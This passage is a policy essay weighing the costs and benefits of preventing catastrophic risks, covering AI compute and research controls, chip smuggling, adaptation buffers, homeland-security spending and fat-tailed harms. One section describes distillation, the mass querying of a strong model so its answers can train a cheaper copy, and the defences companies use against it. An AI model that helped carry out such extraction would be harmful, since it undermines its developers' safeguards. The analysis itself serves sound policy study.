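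To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption and whistleblower tips, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

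The 16-chip limit leaves a reasonable margin at the start. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 hidden H100s each ran at 40 percent of that rate, they would need about five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. But if training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same capability would take only about 3.7 × 10²² operations, and the cluster could finish in a little over two months. The run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors would be much less likely to find it.

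This is why the draft also restricts research. If methods kept improving, governments would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, and eventually household computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think they shouldn't want to. In the delay formula, chip controls raise m and research limits lower f. If the limits reduced the yearly improvement from 3× to 1.2×, doubling the cost would delay the capability by 3.8 years instead of about eight months. If progress stopped, the control could last indefinitely.

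Scher and colleagues think restrictions on AI research can be verified, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms but doesn't settle which research should be illegal. That will be hard to decide because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

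Falling costs are a weaker objection to this plan at first, because its target is still expensive. Building the next frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and few organisations can do it. Toner explicitly excludes frontier targets from her argument against nonproliferation, and she thinks chip features might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But the objection also applies to a system that nobody can build today once the cost of building it starts to fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

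Verification would also face the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control. An article in War on the Rocks adds that better AI tools for analysing evidence would help inspectors find violations but also let them infer more secrets. A government that expects to win the race to artificial general intelligence within months has little reason to fear a punishment that takes a year to arrive, and RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification deters less as rivals come to believe that the technology is close.

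Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, and they propose approaching it in stages. They warn that if a halt is delayed, more chips will spread and governments may start building secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control who runs it, which takes more invasive monitoring than controlling training.

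### How the controls perform now

Existing controls are much narrower than either proposal, and some chips get past them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is itself a bad sign for controls that depend on knowing where the chips are. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

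Controls on access to the models have had similar trouble. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because American restrictions on the parent companies didn't cover their subsidiaries.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer needs neither the original weights nor all the compute that went into them. CNAS (2026) quotes a White House memorandum from April that describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. In February Anthropic said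 it had found about 16 million such exchanges with Chinese companies, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

ChinaTalk also reports an attempt by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to measure how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute, which the institute thinks should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. Epoch AI's measured gap, about seven months on average, is close to the 6.5 months that would remain.

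The delay formula gives a similar figure if it allows for growth in the follower's own computing power. If that grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is

ln m / ln(f × g)

With f at 3 and g at 4.1, the historical growth rate for notable models, a sixteenfold disadvantage means a lag of about 13 months. The agreement is only a rough check, since both calculations draw on similar historical trends. But it suggests why even a very large disadvantage in chips has produced a fairly short lag.

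Anthropic and OpenAI now defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China already offer access through foreign intermediaries. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the model's code and actions even if its reasoning is hidden. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) expresses doubt that technical measures alone will change the incentives.

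For terrorism, the most important delay is the one before a comparable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) appears. In 2026 Epoch AI put this lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures measure when someone publishes a comparable model, but a novice may not be able to use it until later, since the largest open models still need expensive machines. However, the publisher may be outside the reach of American law. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most Chinese companies release their best models openly.

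### Adapting in the time available

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience partly because they think society will have more time to adapt than the speed of AI research suggests. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and people have to change how they work before the products have much effect. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because the large gains came only after owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. If AI spreads in the same way, governments can improve their defences as specific dangers appear, and drastic controls could do more harm than good.

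This argument is stronger for ordinary businesses than for attackers. A hospital can't use an AI system that makes dangerous mistakes, and regulators can make it wait for proof that the system is safe. A criminal can attack a thousand companies with a tool that fails 990 times and still have ten victims. Slow adoption also weakens defence, because the hospital may be just as slow to install better security. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is somewhat stronger in biology, because knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo found.

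Toner wants to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability, to prepare defenses. During that time only a few developers have the capability, but everyone can see roughly what attackers will be able to do next. For cyberattacks, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery. For pandemics, she suggests monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, preparing to make vaccines quickly and screening DNA orders. Many of these measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

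Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability or by testing models earlier so that defenders know what is coming. Toner therefore supports limited nonproliferation to gain time but opposes a permanent regime against misuse. Sytsma reaches a similar conclusion and would use the time to protect the materials and services that turn an AI capability into actual harm. Those materials and services may stay scarce after the models have spread.

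Scher and colleagues reply that defence may be impossible against some weapons, or may arrive too late. Toner accepts that buffers could be too short, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to human misuse, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence against biological attacks that use AI, and warns that some will take years to build and test.

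Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities, shows how short the buffer for defenders can be. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June 2026 the company suspended access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, to comply with an American government directive. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* says the curbs applied to foreign nationals, including researchers at American laboratories. If so, foreign defenders also lost access for part of the buffer. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model of similar ability within months.

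A few months can be enough for a browser maker, which can fix a flaw and send the update to most users within days. An electricity company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can replace a vulnerable controller. If the company needs 18 months and open models catch up in four to seven, it is exposed for 11 to 14 months.

Defenders may still have the better model during that time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a doubling time of five months for AI's cyber capabilities, so open models that are four to seven months behind are about one doubling behind. Toner thinks this advantage will help in some cases. But a better model can't protect the electricity company's old controller until somebody installs the fix.

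Fist and colleagues want to prepare several options at once, including tools to verify agreements, stronger defences and a longer American lead over China. It would be difficult to lengthen the buffer only by raising the attacker's cost. To add one year, a control has to multiply that cost by f, the factor by which it falls each year. This factor is five at the rate in the first example and 16 at MIRI's measured rate. Adding two years would require multiplying the cost by 25 or 256.

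## Comparing the cost of prevention with the harm prevented

A government can usually delay attackers a little longer by spending or forbidding more. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm the delay prevents and what people give up for it, much of which never appears in the government's budget.

### What prevention costs and who pays

There are five main kinds of cost:

- Budgets. Taxpayers fund inspectors, guards and licensing offices. The roughly $200 million a year that the IAEA spends on safeguards comes to less than three cents per person worldwide. National programmes can be much larger. In the mid-2020s the American Department of Energy spent roughly $2.5 billion a year on nuclear nonproliferation.
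- Lost trade. Exporters and their customers bear most of this. In April 2025 the American government began requiring licences for a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.
- Lost research and peaceful uses. If a ban on mirror ribosomes prevents a new drug, the patients who would have taken it bear the cost. They will probably never know, so nobody lobbies for them.
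- Liberty. Gaibulloev and Sandler, in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, count the trading away of civil freedoms for security among the effects of the 2001 attacks. People whom the police wrongly suspect lose the most.
- Harm from enforcement. This falls mainly on civilians in the target country, as it did in Iraq and Iran.

Budgets are easier to count than liberty or lives, so they tend to get too much weight. Liberty has no market price, and an analyst who leaves it out in effect values it at zero. The cost of a war can look low to the government that starts it because most of the dead are foreigners. When American agencies assess safety rules, they value each death prevented at about $10 million. At that value, every 1,000 deaths in a war would add about $10 billion to its cost, but the Pentagon's figures for the Iran war don't include the value of lives lost.

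### The break-even test

Let p be the yearly probability of an attack without the measure, H the harm it would do, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure prevents an average of p × r × H in harm each year. If it costs C a year, it pays when

p > C/(rH)

A preventive measure breaks even when its cost equals the expected harm it prevents. A measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion attack breaks even if the probability of an attack without it is 2 percent a year. An official who uses this test only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2 percent.

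The formula also shows how effective a measure must be to break even. If the chance of the attack is 1 percent a year, the $10 billion measure breaks even only if it removes all of the risk. If the chance is half a percent, the measure costs more than the expected harm it prevents, even if it works perfectly.

Leaving out some of the costs can easily change whether a measure appears worthwhile. If the measure also costs $30 billion a year in lost trade and research, the break-even probability rises from 2 to 8 percent. IAEA safeguards pass the test easily. Even if they removed only a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion nuclear disaster, they would break even at a probability of 0.2 percent a year.

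### American homeland security after 2001

The best-known application of the test concerns American spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimate that by 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security and the related intelligence than before the attacks. (This is the same Mueller who is sceptical about nuclear terrorism.)

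They chose assumptions that favour the spending. Their $75 billion leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, private security and the time that passengers lose at airports. It also leaves out about 500 additional road deaths a year among people who drive to avoid airport delays. They assume that older security measures and a more watchful public remove 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45 percent. For attacks that each do $100 million in damage, the break-even number is then

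$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 a year

In Mueller and Stewart's formula, 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed with no protection, although they describe it as the number the new spending would have to stop. The older measures and the public stop half of these attacks, the new spending stops 45 percent, or 750, and 83 still succeed. The table gives the total and the number stopped by the new spending for attacks of different sizes.

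| Damage per attack | Comparable attack | Break-even number without protection | Number the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, if it had worked | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 (an upper estimate) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | About 1 a year | 1 in 3 years |
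| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in central Manhattan | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

Even with the correction, the spending costs far more than the damage it prevents. The United States has had far fewer than 83 successful attacks of this size a year. If one a year succeeds despite the protection, then by the same percentages 20 would succeed without any protection, and the new spending stops nine of them. At $100 million each, those nine attacks would do $0.9 billion in damage, about 1 percent of the new spending.

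Part of the problem was that officials rarely made this kind of calculation. According to Mueller and Stewart, the Department of Homeland Security often gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. The break-even test multiplies the probability of an attack by the harm, so the same target would score zero.

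### Attacks that never happened

Defenders of the spending can object that when a group gives up because airports look too well guarded, it leaves no record. The spending could therefore be preventing far more than 20 attacks a year.

Mueller and Stewart reply that, without the protection, terrorists would have to kill more than 3,000 additional Americans a year for the risk to approach levels that regulators usually find unacceptable. They say that all the plots exposed since 2001 would together have killed far fewer people than that. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because it leaves out the plots that people never started.

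The interception rate is better evidence. If the new measures stopped 750 attacks a year and missed only one, they would have to stop about 99.9 percent of the attempts that got past the older measures. That rate is hard to believe, because passengers and crew, not airport screeners, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009, and a street vendor reported the Times Square bomb. Britain, Canada and Australia also spent less than half as much in proportion to their size, and none of them had hundreds of successful attacks a year. Deterrence probably makes the spending somewhat more valuable than the visible record suggests, but the deterrent effect would have to be enormous to justify the spending.

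### Attacks that would be much worse

A second objection is that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst possible one. The economist Michael Intriligator raised it in *On “Transnational Terrorism”* (2007), a reply to another cost-benefit study of terrorism. He argued that terrorists might well acquire weapons of mass destruction within 5 to 15 years, and that a nuclear attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even millions. The 15 years ended in 2022 without such an attack, but the possible loss is still as large.

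Mueller and Stewart's upper estimate is that a nuclear bomb in Manhattan might cost $5 trillion. At that figure, the whole $75 billion a year would break even if one bomb would otherwise go off every 30 years. That is 3.3 percent a year, almost the same as the 3.4 percent in Bunn's example, so someone who accepts Bunn's figures could conclude that the spending was roughly worth its cost.

But the calculation assumes that the spending removes 45 percent of the nuclear risk, and most of the money went to protection against ordinary bombs and hijackers. Mueller and Stewart say that anyone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money directly on preventing it, which makes the test much easier to pass. If a programme to secure nuclear material cost $2.5 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk of a $5 trillion attack, it would break even if the chance of an attack were half a percent a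 year. Bunn's estimate and Lewis's 2 percent are both well above that, but Mueller's is far below it. With six attempts per decade, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, even a programme that removed all the risk would be worth only about $3 million a year.

Insurance prices suggest that terrorism poses a low risk to ordinary buildings. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a less than 1 in 30,000 chance of an attack each year. But the American government had agreed to cover part of the insurers' losses from a large attack, which makes the premium weaker evidence of low risk.

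### What different policies return

Intriligator was responding to *The Challenge of Terrorism* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2008), which compares several ways of fighting terrorism across borders and estimates the benefit of each per dollar spent. It was written for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending money on global problems.

| Policy | Benefit per dollar | Main assumption |
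|---|---|---|
| Security measures in place after 2001 | 4 to 10 cents | They caused the whole 34 percent fall in attacks |
| More military action against terrorists | 5 to 12 cents | Attacks fall by 13 percent for two years |
| A quarter more spending on defences | 28 to 30 cents | Attacks fall by a quarter, with none moving to other targets |
| More cooperation between police forces and against terrorist finance | $5 to $16 | It prevents one $1 billion attack every year |

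Most of the estimated benefit of the first three policies comes from economic growth that terrorism would otherwise have prevented. The defensive measures cost at least $298 billion over five years and saved about $28 billion in output. After 2001, terrorists made fewer but deadlier attacks, and the average number of deaths rose by 67 a year. Placing a much higher value on each life hardly changes the result, since the deaths are few compared with the billions spent.

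The high return on cooperation depends almost entirely on an assumption about how many attacks it prevents. Cooperation would cost about $65 million to $187 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented a $1 billion attack every 5 to 16 years. That seems plausible, though a single country that shelters terrorists' money could undo much of the work. Sandler and colleagues also consider a more even-handed American foreign policy, which they think would cost little and might reduce attacks, though they don't know by how much.

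Sandler and colleagues accept that a greater threat of nuclear, biological or chemical terrorism would make the expensive policies look better. By a rough calculation from their figures, the defensive measures would have to prevent about another $57 billion in harm a year to break even. If a nuclear attack caused a $5 trillion loss, they would have to lower its yearly probability by about 1.1 percentage points. They could do this only if the probability would otherwise be higher than that, and people's estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude.

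### Why the last percent is so expensive

A measure that easily passes the break-even test may still be worth buying only up to a point. If each layer of defence costs the same and stops half of the attempts that reach it, the first layer removes 50 percent of the original risk, the second 25 percent and the third 12.5 percent.

If q is the share of the risk that all the layers remove together, their cost is

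k × ln(1/(1 − q))

where k is a constant that depends on how expensive each layer is. As q approaches 1, the cost grows without limit. Let u be the residual risk, the share that remains, so that u = 1 − q. The total yearly cost is then the cost of protection plus the average harm that still gets through:

k × ln(1/u) + pHu

Here p is the yearly probability of an attack without any protection. Reducing u a little further costs k/u per unit and saves pH per unit. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

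u = k/(pH)

When k is $1 billion and pH is $20 billion, the best residual risk is 5 percent. The table shows the results for lower and higher residual risks.

| Residual risk | Cost of protection | Average harm remaining | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.7 billion | $10 billion | $10.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.3 billion | $2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 5% | $3.0 billion | $1 billion | $4.0 billion |
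| 1% | $4.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 0.1% | $6.9 billion | $0.02 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 0% | Infinite | None | Infinite |

A greater harm justifies more protection but never complete protection. If the harm were a hundred times as large, the best level of remaining risk would be 0.05 percent, and protection would cost about $7.6 billion a year, only two and a half times as much as before.

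If the $20 billion comes from a 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack, the best policy still leaves a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. Over a century, that adds up to about a 10 percent chance of at least one attack, which a government that followed the calculation exactly would be choosing to accept.

The formula assumes that the layers fail independently and that another layer is always available at the same price. If a single cause can defeat several layers at once, the last percent of prevention is even more expensive.

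### When completeness has a finite price

Complete prevention can be affordable if a government can remove the danger instead of adding more layers of defence. If the only stock of an essential ingredient is in one building and nobody can make more, destroying it eliminates the risk for a one-time cost. In the example above, protecting the stock costs $4 billion a year, including the harm that still occurs. At an interest rate of 5 percent, destroying it would be worth a single payment of up to $80 billion.

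Smallpox once came close to meeting these conditions. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are known to have kept the virus. If both had destroyed their stocks then, and nobody had hidden any, the virus would have been gone. But in 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. Destroying the last stocks of smallpox now would remove one route to the virus, but someone could still build it from DNA. The laboratories would also lose material they use to test drugs and vaccines.

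Removing highly enriched uranium from a country has a similar limit, because someone with an enrichment plant can make more.

### Harm without a known limit

Each calculation so far has used a definite figure for H. But nobody knows how bad an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could be, and the average harm may depend almost entirely on the worst cases.

Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 percent, of a $10 trillion disaster 0.1 percent, of a $100 trillion disaster 0.01 percent, and so on without end. Each disaster adds $10 billion to the average yearly harm, so the average is infinite. If the probability instead fell by a factor of 20 with each tenfold increase in damage, the disasters would add $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, for a total of $20 billion. Both lists start with the same disaster, and no one could realistically collect enough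 data to distinguish them for the largest disasters.

A probability distribution has a fat tail when outcomes become rare only slowly as they get more extreme. In a 2009 article about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman used this idea in what he called the dismal theorem. He showed that limited data about how variable the future is can be enough to produce a fat tail. He also made the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In one common version, someone living on 1 percent of today's consumption values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as someone does today, and the value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a fat enough tail, the chance of near-zero consumption doesn't fall fast enough to offset this increase. The expected value of another dollar in the future is then infinite, and people today should apparently give up almost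 anything to provide it.

Weitzman thought the infinity showed that the result of such an analysis depends heavily on where the analyst caps the possible loss, so a precise-looking figure can be misleading. He didn't take the infinity itself literally.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are very averse to risk, and they can't notice the danger and change course in time. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, society would have to spend without limit against any tiny chance of ruin, including an asteroid impact. The economist Robert Pindyck added that the infinity disappears if the value of another dollar has any upper limit. A distribution with a thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending than one with a fat tail.

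The critics are probably right that the harm isn't infinite, since people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. But a finite harm can still be too large for the break-even test to be much help. If each person alive is valued at $10 million, human extinction would cost about $83,000 trillion. A $10 billion measure that halved the risk would break even at a yearly extinction probability of about 1 in 4 million. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is above or below that.

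### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily prevent them all, even if the benefit of preventing each one, considered alone, exceeds the cost.

In their model, preventing a catastrophe costs a permanent share τ of everyone's consumption. If it were the only threat under consideration, people would be willing to give up a share w to be rid of it. For a common degree of risk aversion, let K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1 and B = 1/(1 − w) − 1. The government should then choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that gives the highest value of

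(1 + sum of the Bs) / product of the (1 + K)s

The benefits of the programmes therefore add up, while their costs multiply, because each programme takes a share of income that earlier ones have already reduced. Each further loss also hurts people more because they are poorer.

Take six threats, each of which would cost 20 percent of consumption to prevent and is worth 30 percent on its own. Every one of them passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The formula gives these values:

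| Threats prevented | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

The best choice is to prevent two of the six. Preventing all six is worse than preventing none, because it would leave people with only 26 percent of their income.

The interaction between programmes matters mainly when policies are very expensive. If each of the six programmes cost 0.1 percent of consumption and was worth 0.15 percent, the government should pay for all six. Most nonproliferation programmes cost far less than that, so they can usually be judged one at a time. Universal surveillance or a long worldwide halt to AI development could be large enough for the interaction to matter.

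### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person.

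His model has a single moment of danger at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. The other main assumptions are these:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent.
- Half of that risk can't be removed at any price.
- Spending equal to a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and another year's GDP would remove half of what then remained.
- People care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

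Like the layers of defence above, this spending has diminishing returns and never removes all of the risk. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent. If people also value a future generation the size of today's population, it rises to 29.5 percent.

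Because these inputs are so uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with different values. The average result was 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In about 65 percent of the runs the result was at least 1 percent, and in 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

The main result in this March 2025 draft looks far too high, even on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at an annual GDP of $85,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count ten years of reduced consumption as one. If all ten years count, the first dollar of spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The averages from the simulations would fall too.

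Spending on AI risk could still be worthwhile. If the initial risk is 5 percent and the other assumptions stay the same, the corrected calculation gives about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. However, the questions covered a longer period than the next decade.

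The break-even test is a simpler way to judge a proposal. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American. At a value of $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. This would mean removing about a twelfth of the risk if it is 1 percent, or a sixtieth if it is 5 percent. Nobody has good evidence on whether such spending would achieve this, and it surely depends on what the money buys. Controls that delay a dangerous capability by only a few months would pass the test only if those months were used very effectively to reduce the risk.

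### Do infinite stakes justify any cost?

Some people argue that extinction is so bad that we should accept any sacrifice to make it less likely. Its victims would include everyone who might have lived later, perhaps over millions of years. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often rely on a version of this argument that treats the harm as finite.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument implies people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk, and they don't think democratic governments can base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do now. If so, governments can do a great deal without first settling how much to value future generations.

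Very high stakes also count against a preventive measure if it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. If the measure removes a share r of the original risk p but adds a new risk e of an equally bad outcome, its net yearly benefit is

(rp − e) × H − C

As H grows, the cost C matters less, but the sign of the net benefit still depends on whether rp is greater than e. A worldwide surveillance system might halve a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction but add a 0.06 percent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny that is just as bad. The total risk would then rise from 0.10 to 0.11 percent a year, and a larger H would increase the net harm. The same reasoning applies to an attack on another country's data centres that might start a nuclear war. Treating H as infinite doesn't help, because the expected benefit and the expected harm are then both infinite and the difference between them is undefined.

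Treating extinction as infinitely bad also doesn't help a government choose between dangers, because a programme that lowers its probability by 1 percentage point and one that lowers it by a trillionth would both have infinite value. The government has to compare how much each programme reduces the total probability of extinction per dollar. If $10 billion could reduce either the risk from pandemics by 0.05 percentage points or the risk from AI by 0.01, the money should go to pandemics first, however bad extinction is.

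Money spent on prevention could instead save people from ordinary causes of death. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save 1.5 million lives. The estimate is old, and some of the cheapest opportunities may be gone. If it still holds, a $2 billion programme to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a billion people would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points to save as many lives on average.
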